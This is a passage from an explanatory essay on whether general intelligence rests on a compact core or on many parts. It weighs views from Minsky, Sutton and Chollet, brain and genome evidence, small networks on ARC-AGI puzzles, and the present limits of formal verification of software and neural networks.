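A much smaller experiment gives some idea of how far a few principles can go. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, for ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's sets of unfamiliar puzzles. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, and people can read all of its reasoning. That is impressive for so little computation, but systems based on language models have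 since come close to the maximum score on the same benchmark. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide AlexNot's search, so it isn't a pure example of a compact core. Combined with a neural system, it did better than either did alone.

### Arguments for many parts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the classic statement of the opposite view in his "Society of Mind" theory of the 1970s and 1980s. He thought that a mind consists of many simple processes that are very different from one another. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Minsky attributes the power of intelligence to "our vast diversity, not... any single, perfect principle". He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which have been shown to do different mental work.

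Nielsen replies that different structures may still have a common origin, just as one force explains the different motions of comets and planets. This is a fair reason to doubt that Minsky's evidence settles the matter, but it doesn't fully answer him, because anyone who wants to prove what a finished machine will do has to deal with its actual parts, even if they have a common origin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Minsky on this in the early 2000s. In an early paper he wrote that intelligence expresses "a complex set of principles", and described it as a system of specialised, interdependent subsystems. Byrnes recalls that he later became the leading advocate of the scenario in which a small team creates superintelligence with little computing power. That scenario fits a compact core better, but doesn't strictly require one. A system with many principles might still run on a small computer,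 and the early paper already discussed how an AI might improve itself. If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that intelligence is intelligible but doesn't say how many principles it has. His emphasis has moved from the number of principles to whether people can understand them.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, expects general intelligence to need a large architecture made of many different, closely connected parts. He doesn't think people can build one by hand, because they would have to design each part and its connections to all the others. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, so even if only one pair in a hundred needs attention, the designers have about 5,000 interactions to work out. Thórisson proposes a system that builds most of its own architecture from a small starting program. AERA, an experimental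 system from his group, works along these lines. So although he expects the finished system to have many parts, the portion that people write could be small.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a general algorithm. In an exchange published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he predicts "better and better gadgets" rather than a "wonder algorithm". He accepts general intelligence as a way to describe differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He argues that intelligence is always the ability to achieve some goal in some environment, so unless a system knows everything about the world, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

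Aaronson takes the idea of superhuman general intelligence seriously. Pinker's argument doesn't rule it out, because the number of goals a system can pursue implies little about the number of mechanisms it needs. A program with a model of its world and a general planning method can pursue any goal in that world, given enough time. Pinker's argument is stronger when time is limited, because methods that exploit the peculiarities of one task are usually faster. A general system would then benefit from acquiring many specialised skills, but it could still acquire them all with the same learning rule.

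*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* bases a similar argument on the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the real world, but the essay suggests it might apply to a degree. The less regularity there is to exploit, the more a general intelligence would have to be an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers.

A reader replied to the essay that an environment with more regularity to exploit can require a more complicated method. The reply compared two searches for the highest point in a landscape. On a broad, smooth hill covered in random bumps, the bumps limit how well anyone can do, and the best method is simply to estimate the shape of the hill and go to the middle. On a flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes, someone who knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, but must learn the position of each one separately. The reader thought that the real world has simple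 laws but that historical accidents have made its parts very different, so the best approach may be a general way of learning specialised methods.

Engineers also combine different methods. Gary Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, examines leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which puts a language model inside a larger conventional program. He found a 3,167-line file at its centre that consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. Marcus, who has argued for such hybrids for 25 years, concludes that Claude Code's success comes from the combination and not from larger models. The file shows that a successful product has many hand-written parts. Comparing the same language model with and without the rules would measure how much they contribute, which the branch count does not. Marcus calls the conventional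 code a mess, so it is unclear how much of its complexity the task requires.

### Evidence from brains

The best-known evidence that general intelligence has many parts is that some brain regions are specialised. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes how people with damage to one part of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still telling other objects apart. In a much rarer condition, people can tell faces apart but not other objects. If one general mechanism recognised faces and other objects, damage to it should impair both abilities.

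Perceptual narrowing seems to make the specialisation even finer. At six months, babies are about as good at telling monkey faces apart as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. In another experiment the essay cites, three-month-old white babies recognised familiar faces from all four racial groups tested, but by nine months they recognised only white faces. The essay presents this as strong evidence against a general algorithm for perception.

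It is weaker evidence than that, because a general learner that mostly saw one kind of face would probably narrow in the same way, as a neural network does when its training photographs come mostly from one group. The evidence from brain damage has a similar limitation, because learning can create specialised regions. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds especially to written words, in roughly the same place in most people, though writing is only about 5,000 years old and there has been little time for a region to evolve for it. Practice at chess or the piano may also develop dedicated circuits. These findings show that the adult brain has many specialised parts, but not that it started with them.

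Rewiring experiments test the learning rule more directly. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported redirecting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Groups of cells there came to respond to visual features much as cells in normal visual cortex do, and they formed a similar but less orderly map. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. As Nielsen notes, these tests covered only the crudest aspects of vision, so the experiment is limited evidence that different regions learn by common principles. Similar evidence comes from people blind from birth, whose visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille.

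The cortex is also fairly uniform. Almost all of it has the same six layers, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic computation. Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay drew on this kind of evidence to describe the brain as a universal learning machine, which gets most of its mental abilities from general learning and few from modules that evolution designed. However, a standard map divides each hemisphere of the cortex into 52 areas because their cells and layers differ visibly. The uniformity also doesn't extend to other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum and the brainstem. Auditory and visual cortex are closely related, so swapping their inputs can't show that any part of the brain could do the work of any other.

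Nielsen lists behaviours found in every human culture: music, dance, pronouns, swear words and the taboo on incest between mother and son. He also cites evidence that similar brain areas control many behaviours in all people. Some of this is probably innate, but what is innate could be drives rather than skills. A baby that finds voices and faces especially interesting will learn a great deal about them with an ordinary learning rule. Even if the learning rule were simple, the list of drives might be long and untidy, and the drives might be the hardest part to handle in a proof that a similar machine would behave well.

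The evidence suggests that a fairly general way of learning, started off by innate structure and drives, produces most of the adult brain's specialised skills. Global workspace theory proposes one way for the brain's specialised parts to work together. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares the workspace to a staff meeting. The brain handles routine tasks automatically, but in an unfamiliar situation its specialised modules share information and draw on one another's abilities. The theory is mainly about consciousness and has many rivals, though some AI researchers have built workspaces into their systems.

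None of this establishes what a machine would need. Evolution works by small changes to what already exists, so our ancestors may have had a many-part brain that no series of useful small steps could turn into a compact one. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* acknowledges this but still counts the human brain as evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, because ensembles would be more common if nothing else worked. That seems right, but a single evolutionary line is limited evidence.

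### Simple methods, complex contents

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took a middle position in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, systems built on human knowledge of the subject eventually lost to search and learning, general methods that made better use of growing computing power. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are irreducibly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and store this complexity, not the contents themselves. Bennett (2025) draws on the same lesson in a short overview of AGI, which treats search and approximation as the two basic tools for making adaptive systems.

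Sutton's position allows for both a compact core and many parts, because a simple learning rule can produce a complex trained system. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet makes the same separation by comparing skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. A road network may be very complicated even if every road crew follows the same short manual.

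Many of the positions turn out to be closer than they first appeared:

| Position | Learning rule | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Perhaps under 10,000 lines of code | The same code with a large knowledge base |
| Sutton | A few general methods | Contents too complex to write by hand |
| Thórisson | A small program that can extend itself | A large architecture with many different parts |
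| Ensemble hypothesis | A general way to produce and combine specialists | Many specialists |
| Minsky | Many different processes | Many different processes |

Much of the argument between Ngo and Kosoy disappears in the same way. Kosoy's "better evolutions" correspond to learning rules and Ngo's "better birds" to trained systems, so a simple theory might exist for learning rules but not for trained systems. The ensemble hypothesis also seems to conflict less with the compact one. A reader of the essay pointed out that the ensemble hypothesis covers both systems with a fixed set of specialists and systems that can make new specialists as needed. The author replied that only the second kind was intended, because no fixed set could cover every problem a system might meet. A system that makes new specialists could have a compact learning rule.

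Minsky's view doesn't fit so easily, because he thought the brain's innate machinery was diverse too. He and Sutton disagree about how much a designer has to build in before a system can learn well from a realistic amount of experience and computing time. The theorems don't settle this, because Legg's lower bound on the complexity of a predictor matters mainly for sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute, and the short universal methods are far too slow to use. If, as Hutter suggests, evolution spent enormous computing power on finding useful information, a practical learning rule might need some of that information. The human genome limits how much of it evolution could have passed on, but the limit is high.

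*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that if intelligence is an ensemble of specialists, a better way of making specialists helps a system learn new subjects faster but doesn't make it more accurate in the subjects it already knows. If intelligence is a compact algorithm, a better algorithm would improve performance in every subject. The essay therefore predicts that AI progress will be much slower if intelligence is an ensemble. One reader replied that an AI could run many copies of itself and learn all the subjects in parallel, which would reduce the difference considerably. Another noted that even a single general process has to learn facts that are useful in only one field, such as which chess positions are strong. The finding that people who practise one skill seldom improve at unrelated ones is therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

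Even if Chollet and Sutton agreed about the size of the learning rule, they could still disagree about whether anyone could read what it learns. In Chollet's design, the system would store its knowledge as short symbolic programs that a person could check separately. The methods Sutton favours have mostly produced neural networks, whose knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. Short programs would be a much better starting point for a proof. AlexNot shows that such programs can solve some unfamiliar puzzles, but nobody has shown that a generally intelligent system could keep all its knowledge in this form, or that people could follow millions of programs that call one another.

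## How large have capable systems turned out to be?

In both humans and language models, a small learning rule produces a large trained system, a pattern that Chollet, Sutton and Thórisson could all accept. But a few much smaller networks also do well on puzzles meant to test reasoning, so it is unclear how much of that size is necessary.

### The human genome and the human brain

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome fits into 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. A person has two copies, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little. The adult brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each synapse stored one bit, the brain would hold about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

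*Lost in translation* makes the same comparison and notes that its assumptions understate the gap, because probably not all of the genome matters to the brain and a synapse can encode more than one bit. The paper concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

The genome therefore limits only the inborn specification, which includes the learning rule and any innate skills and drives. Experience adds more information to the adult mind. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person would have to take in 100,000 bits a second to fill $10^{14}$ synapses with one bit each. This is possible in principle, since by common estimates the eyes alone send the brain millions of bits a second. But the number of synapses probably overstates how much a person has learned, because chance events during growth also affect the wiring. These events lengthen an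 exact description of the brain without making the brain more capable.

Even the inborn specification could exceed 800 megabytes, because a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. In terms of description length, the egg and the womb act as the interpreter, and nobody has measured how much information they contribute. Probably little of it concerns thinking, since the same kind of cellular machinery builds the liver, and the mother's own genome specifies most of what is in the egg.

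The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that animals function well soon after birth mainly because of innate mechanisms, and that their genomes encode rules for wiring the brain. A very simple animal's genome could instead list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons at each synapse takes about 17 bits, so the full list would take roughly 14 kilobytes, which would easily fit in the worm's genome.

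A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive encoding of a mouse's connections would take roughly 10 terabytes. It describes development as a kind of decompression. As cells divide, related cells form patterns of gene activity across the growing brain, and nerve fibres can navigate by these patterns. Most conceivable wiring diagrams could never arise this way, so the genome has to supply far less information than the naive encoding contains.

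Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) studied it in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, using a compact "genome" to generate the connections of a much larger network. They found that the genome could be orders of magnitude smaller than the network and still produce one that performed well before any training. Real genomes do something comparable. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of hatchling turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape.

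These innate behaviours make it hard to tell how much of the genome's 800 megabytes describes a learning rule. At 40 characters a line, 800 megabytes would be 20 million lines of code, about 2,000 times the length of the 10,000-line program Chollet has in mind. This upper bound is consistent with his estimate, but also with a learning rule that needs millions of lines of inborn structure to work.

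### Short training programs and trillion-parameter models

The learning rule of a language model is much easier to inspect. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published microgpt, a Python program of about 200 lines that trains a very small language model and generates text with it, without using a machine-learning library. The code defines the network, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in predicting the next character, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. At 40 characters a line, the program is about 64,000 bits long, or a hundred-thousandth of the genome's limit.

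The program is far too slow to train a useful model. Karpathy's nanochat, at about 8,000 lines, can train a simple chatbot on rented hardware, though it relies on large software libraries. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used nanochat to train a language model with 286 million parameters in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*. AI companies keep their training code private. It is no doubt much longer, but much of the extra code presumably makes training faster and more reliable on thousands of chips.

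But a genome and a training program don't do quite the same job. A newborn has skills and drives, while an untrained language model has neither and is then trained on far more text than any person could read. The model's learning rule may be so short only because the model gets so much more data.

The trained systems are very large. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Only 49 billion are active at a time, because the model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text. This saves computation but helps less with proving things about the model, since different text uses different parameters.

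Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or 2.1 terabytes. That is only an upper limit on how much the model has learned, which researchers have estimated separately. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could memorise. They arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For Mistral Large 4, the two estimates give

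$$1.05\times 10^{12} \times 2 = 2.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.05\times 10^{12} \times 3.6 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}$$

or roughly 260 to 470 gigabytes. That is 330 to 590 times the limit for the human genome, though only a few per cent of the $10^{14}$ bits for the brain's synapses. At Shannon's rough figure of one bit per letter, even the lower estimate would be enough for about five million novels. These are estimates of capacity from much smaller models, so the real amount could be quite different. But the trained system is clearly millions of times larger than the shortest program that could, given enough time and data, train a model of the same general kind.

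### Small networks on unfamiliar puzzles

Most of those five million novels' worth of information may have little to do with reasoning. The ARC-AGI puzzles test reasoning while requiring as little knowledge as possible. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, usually with two attempts. ARC Prize restricts the puzzles to "core knowledge", meaning abilities that people have at birth or learn very early with little teaching, such as recognising objects, counting and simple geometry.

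Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains on nothing except that puzzle. The network turns a block of random numbers $z$ into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of $z$ to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\bigr) + \text{cross-entropy}$$

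The first term measures how much information $z$ carries about the puzzle, compared with pure noise. The second measures how much more information it would take to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Together they approximate the length of a program that prints the puzzle. $L$ does not specify the missing grid, so the network fills it with whatever follows from a short description of the others. Solomonoff induction also gives more weight to short explanations, but CompressARC searches only a narrow family of descriptions, which a computer can do by gradually adjusting numbers.

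CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organiser's technical report, reports that each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A standard image-processing network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75%, so most of the success must come from CompressARC's design and training method. Liao and Gu built the network so that recolouring or rotating a puzzle doesn't change how it works, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one pixel. They also used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve this design, so it contains some information from those puzzles even though the network never trained on them.

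A network this small can be partly readable. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of $z$ still carried information. Liao and Gu could find the rule the network had learned by identifying the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions. They call this a lucky run, because in some repetitions the network lost one of the four parts and typically failed to find the answer.

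*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answers by running a small network many times. The network has two layers and about 7 million parameters. The model keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, scored 37.0% and 4.9%. Adding parameters sometimes made the model worse. On difficult Sudokus, a four-layer version using about the same amount of computation scored 79.5%, compared with 87.4% for the two-layer version, probably because it memorised too much of a small training set.

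The 7 million figure leaves out most of what the model learns. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 6,829,058 parameters in the network and another 448,719,872 in a table. The table has a separate row of 512 numbers for each puzzle and for each rotated or recoloured version of it. The training data also include the example grids from the test puzzles, though not the answers, so the table contains information about every test puzzle before the model tries to solve it.

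*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) tests how much the model depends on this table. Replacing each puzzle's label with a blank or random one cut accuracy from 40% to zero, even though the model still received the grid. The paper suggests that the table may store something like a program for each puzzle, which the small network then runs. Voting over 1,000 versions of each puzzle raised accuracy from 29.25% to 40%, and the model was nearly as accurate after its first round of recursion as after its last. The recursion may still matter during training, but the finished model isn't working through a long chain of reasoning. It also can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

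The table is much larger than it needs to be. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the table has over 500 million parameters for about 1,000 tasks, and suggests that its size should depend on how much information the tasks contain. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a design that shares information between versions of the same puzzle. The new design used a fifteenth of the parameters and slightly improved accuracy. Their full system, CHARM, reached 84% on ARC-AGI-1 with 44 million parameters in total, and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2 with 57 million.

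Much of CHARM's improvement came from additional training examples, which doubled its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 18.6% to 37.2% in a controlled comparison. A coding agent based on GPT-5.4, a large language model, wrote programs to generate these examples for all 1,000 training puzzles, so some of the small system's ability came from a much larger system's understanding of the rules. In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues trained the shared network on ARC-AGI-1, froze it, and fitted only 512 new numbers for each unseen puzzle. The system solved 10.8% of 114 public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

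The designs are still getting simpler. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single state, parts of which change quickly and parts slowly. With a network of the same size, this version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Small differences like these call for some caution, because Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) found in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* that the amount of training before and during the test can change scores considerably.

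| System | Learned parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | What it had in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000, learned afresh for each puzzle | 20% | Not reported | A network designed by hand for these puzzles |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus 449 million in the table for ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 7.8% | Other puzzles, and the examples from the test puzzles |
| CHARM | 44 million (57 million for ARC-AGI-2) | 84% | 46.7% | The same, plus generated examples |
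| Best large language models | Mostly unpublished | 98% | Close to the maximum | Vast amounts of text and other data |

The small systems' scores come from public puzzles, but ARC Prize tests the large models on puzzles it doesn't publish, so the comparison is approximate. The model that scored 98% is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of 52 cents per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was below 1%, but in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The small networks described here take in a grid and output a grid, so they couldn't play these games without substantial changes.

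Their results are good evidence that finding a rule from a few examples doesn't always take billions of parameters, but weak evidence that a small system could be general. ARC puzzles are designed to require very little knowledge, and small systems should do best on tasks like that. Each of these systems also relies on a design or training data specific to such puzzles, and none can read a sentence. The same recursive design can learn Sudoku or mazes, but Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for them, and the variant that was best at Sudoku solved no mazes.

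### Could a billion parameters be enough?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy suggested that a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters could eventually be enough for a very capable conversation partner. It would be able to reason and solve problems but would look up most facts, and it would detect when it needed to. He thinks today's models are so large partly because they memorise huge amounts of poor-quality text from the internet. By the storage estimates above, a billion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 billion bits, less than the limit for the human genome.

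The size needed for a given level of performance has certainly been falling. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density. For a model $\mathcal{M}$ with $N_{\mathcal{M}}$ parameters and a test score of $S_{\mathcal{M}}$, the density is

$$\rho(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{f^{-1}(S_{\mathcal{M}})}{N_{\mathcal{M}}}$$

where $f^{-1}(S_{\mathcal{M}})$ is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five common benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

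Going from Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters to a billion would take about ten doublings of density. If the trend continued and applied to everything the model can do, a billion-parameter model would match it in 33 months, around the middle of 2029. Both assumptions are doubtful. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models are used. Public benchmarks can also reward developers who train on similar questions. Xiao and colleagues also found that the usual ways of shrinking a finished model, such as removing parameters or training a small model to imitate a large one, generally produced models with a lower density than the originals.

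The trend also doesn't seem to apply to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual questions and compared models of different ages after adjusting for size. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models did score higher than older models of the same size.

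This difference supports the idea behind the cognitive core, because it suggests that developers can shrink the reasoning part of a model much further than the part that stores facts. But it doesn't show how small the reasoning part can get, or that the two parts can be cleanly separated. A doctor who had to look up every symptom might not know which ones to look for. The theorem about world models gives a more general reason to doubt that the parts can be separated, since an agent that must commit to a choice before it can look something up must already have the relevant information.

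Nobody has yet built a billion-parameter system with the range of abilities of today's largest models. Such a system would still be much larger than the networks people have usually managed to verify, and its behaviour would also depend on whatever information it looked up.

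## How complex a system can be formally analysed today?

In the 2025 edition of the main competition for neural network verifiers, tools proved statements about a network with 138 million parameters, the largest in the competition. A network with a billion parameters would be about seven times that size. Researchers have tried and failed to explain fully how a network with 432 parameters works, but a full explanation would support much broader statements than those the tools proved. What people can analyse depends on the system's size, how it came about and the property they want to prove.

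### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, completed the main proof in 2009, when the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and established functional correctness, which means the code does exactly what its specification describes in every possible situation.

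The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 27 lines for each line of verified code, and no one on the team could keep all of it in their head. The team relied on the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 12 went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert, a verified compiler for C, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

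The proofs about the seL4 kernel now cover about 10,000 lines of code. For some versions, they extend to the machine code and show that one program can't read or change another's data without permission. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. They have found small defects in every part that the proofs rely on but don't cover, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This record is good evidence that such proofs work and that the remaining errors are in what they assume.

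Chollet thinks AGI might fit into 10,000 lines of code, about as much as the seL4 proofs cover, so the size of the code would not be an obstacle to verifying it. But seL4's designers could state what each of its functions was for, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what a general learning rule should do. A proof about the rule's code also wouldn't cover the knowledge the system later acquired.

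### Proofs written by AI

A proof assistant checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so engineers can use proofs from a language model without trusting the model. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a language-model system that proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%) from important parts of the seL4 proof. An earlier system had proved 27%, though on a different sample. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model that suggests proof steps with conventional programs that repair faulty steps and discard dead ends. In both cases people had already stated the theorems, which is a large part of the work.

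AI agents have also written new software together with its proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software, including code for encryption and secure internet connections, and revise it until an automatic prover accepted it. According to a commentary on the paper, the agents produced 77,700 lines of code, none of them written by a person. The prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. The same reduction would cut seL4's 12 person-years to between four and seven person-months.

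That comparison overstates what the agents achieved, because most of their proofs established much less than the seL4 proof. They showed that the code would never crash from errors such as dividing by zero, but proved functional correctness only for selected parts. The prover also missed some defects, which Philipp found by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other programs, or having people review it.

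Other projects have reached a similar scale. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the proof-oriented language F*, describes how agents built a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, in more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. A talk published by Lean (2026), a proof assistant project, covers a 39,000-line proof about a checker for financial programs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but people still had to devise new proof strategies. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still too expensive for most commercial software.

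However easy a proof is to produce, it is only as useful as its specification. According to Clawdbytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It* (2026), Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This requirement is natural and takes one line to state, but a program that didn't compress anything would also meet it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how someone later ran many unusual inputs through a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs the verified program, which the proof relied on but did not cover.

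Agents can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that chose what to specify in three existing programs, proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, with almost no human labour. A person still has to decide whether those theorems express what users need.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

The code that runs a trained network is short and regular, so it is comparatively easy to verify. Verifying it would show that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not what the weights make the network do. To study that, neural network verifiers calculate bounds on the output over a whole range of inputs at once.

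Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron in turn. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, even though at least one of them is always zero.

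A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\max(0,x)$ never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, which is $(x+1)/2$. In the same way, $\max(0,-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

which proves the specification for every $x$ in the range, including the infinitely many values that nobody could test. In a deeper network, the verifier writes the bounds on each layer in terms of the layer before it, until only the inputs remain.

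If the lines are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases. In the example, it could split the range at 0. The second neuron is always off for positive $x$, and the first is always off for negative $x$, so $y$ is at most 1 in both cases. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 undecided neurons could require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$, although the bounds usually settle many of them together. There are far fewer cases when the inputs vary only slightly, because most neurons then stay on or stay off. This is one reason most verified properties concern small regions around a single input.

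### What verifiers can prove about networks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 to 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the best tools had converged on using linear bounds and splitting problems into cases, running on graphics processors.

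The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The winning tool settled all 18 problems about it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to a particular photograph could make the network misclassify it. Some problems allowed changes to every pixel, and others to only one. A network is locally robust for a photograph if none of the allowed changes makes it misclassify that photograph. Proving this for one photograph doesn't establish it for others.

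The same tool did worse on two vision transformers, whose architecture is related to that of language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters, but the tool settled only 125 of 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the tool's developers proposed these problems and had removed images that were easy to verify. It still shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers multiply varying quantities together and use more complicated functions than VGG-16, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate.

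A few problem sets covered much more than the neighbourhood of one input. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its specifications cover whole classes of situations. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Three tools settled all 186 problems, each within about two minutes, and found 47 violations. When researchers first studied these problems in 2017, some took days and others never finished.

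Another set of problems, cersyve, tested whether a simple controlled machine would be safe across the entire range of states it could be in. The winning tool settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. When a network has so few inputs, each representing a quantity such as speed or angle, an engineer can write down exactly which situations a rule covers. Nobody can do this for all photographs of pedestrians, because each photograph has about 150,000 pixel values with no individual meaning.

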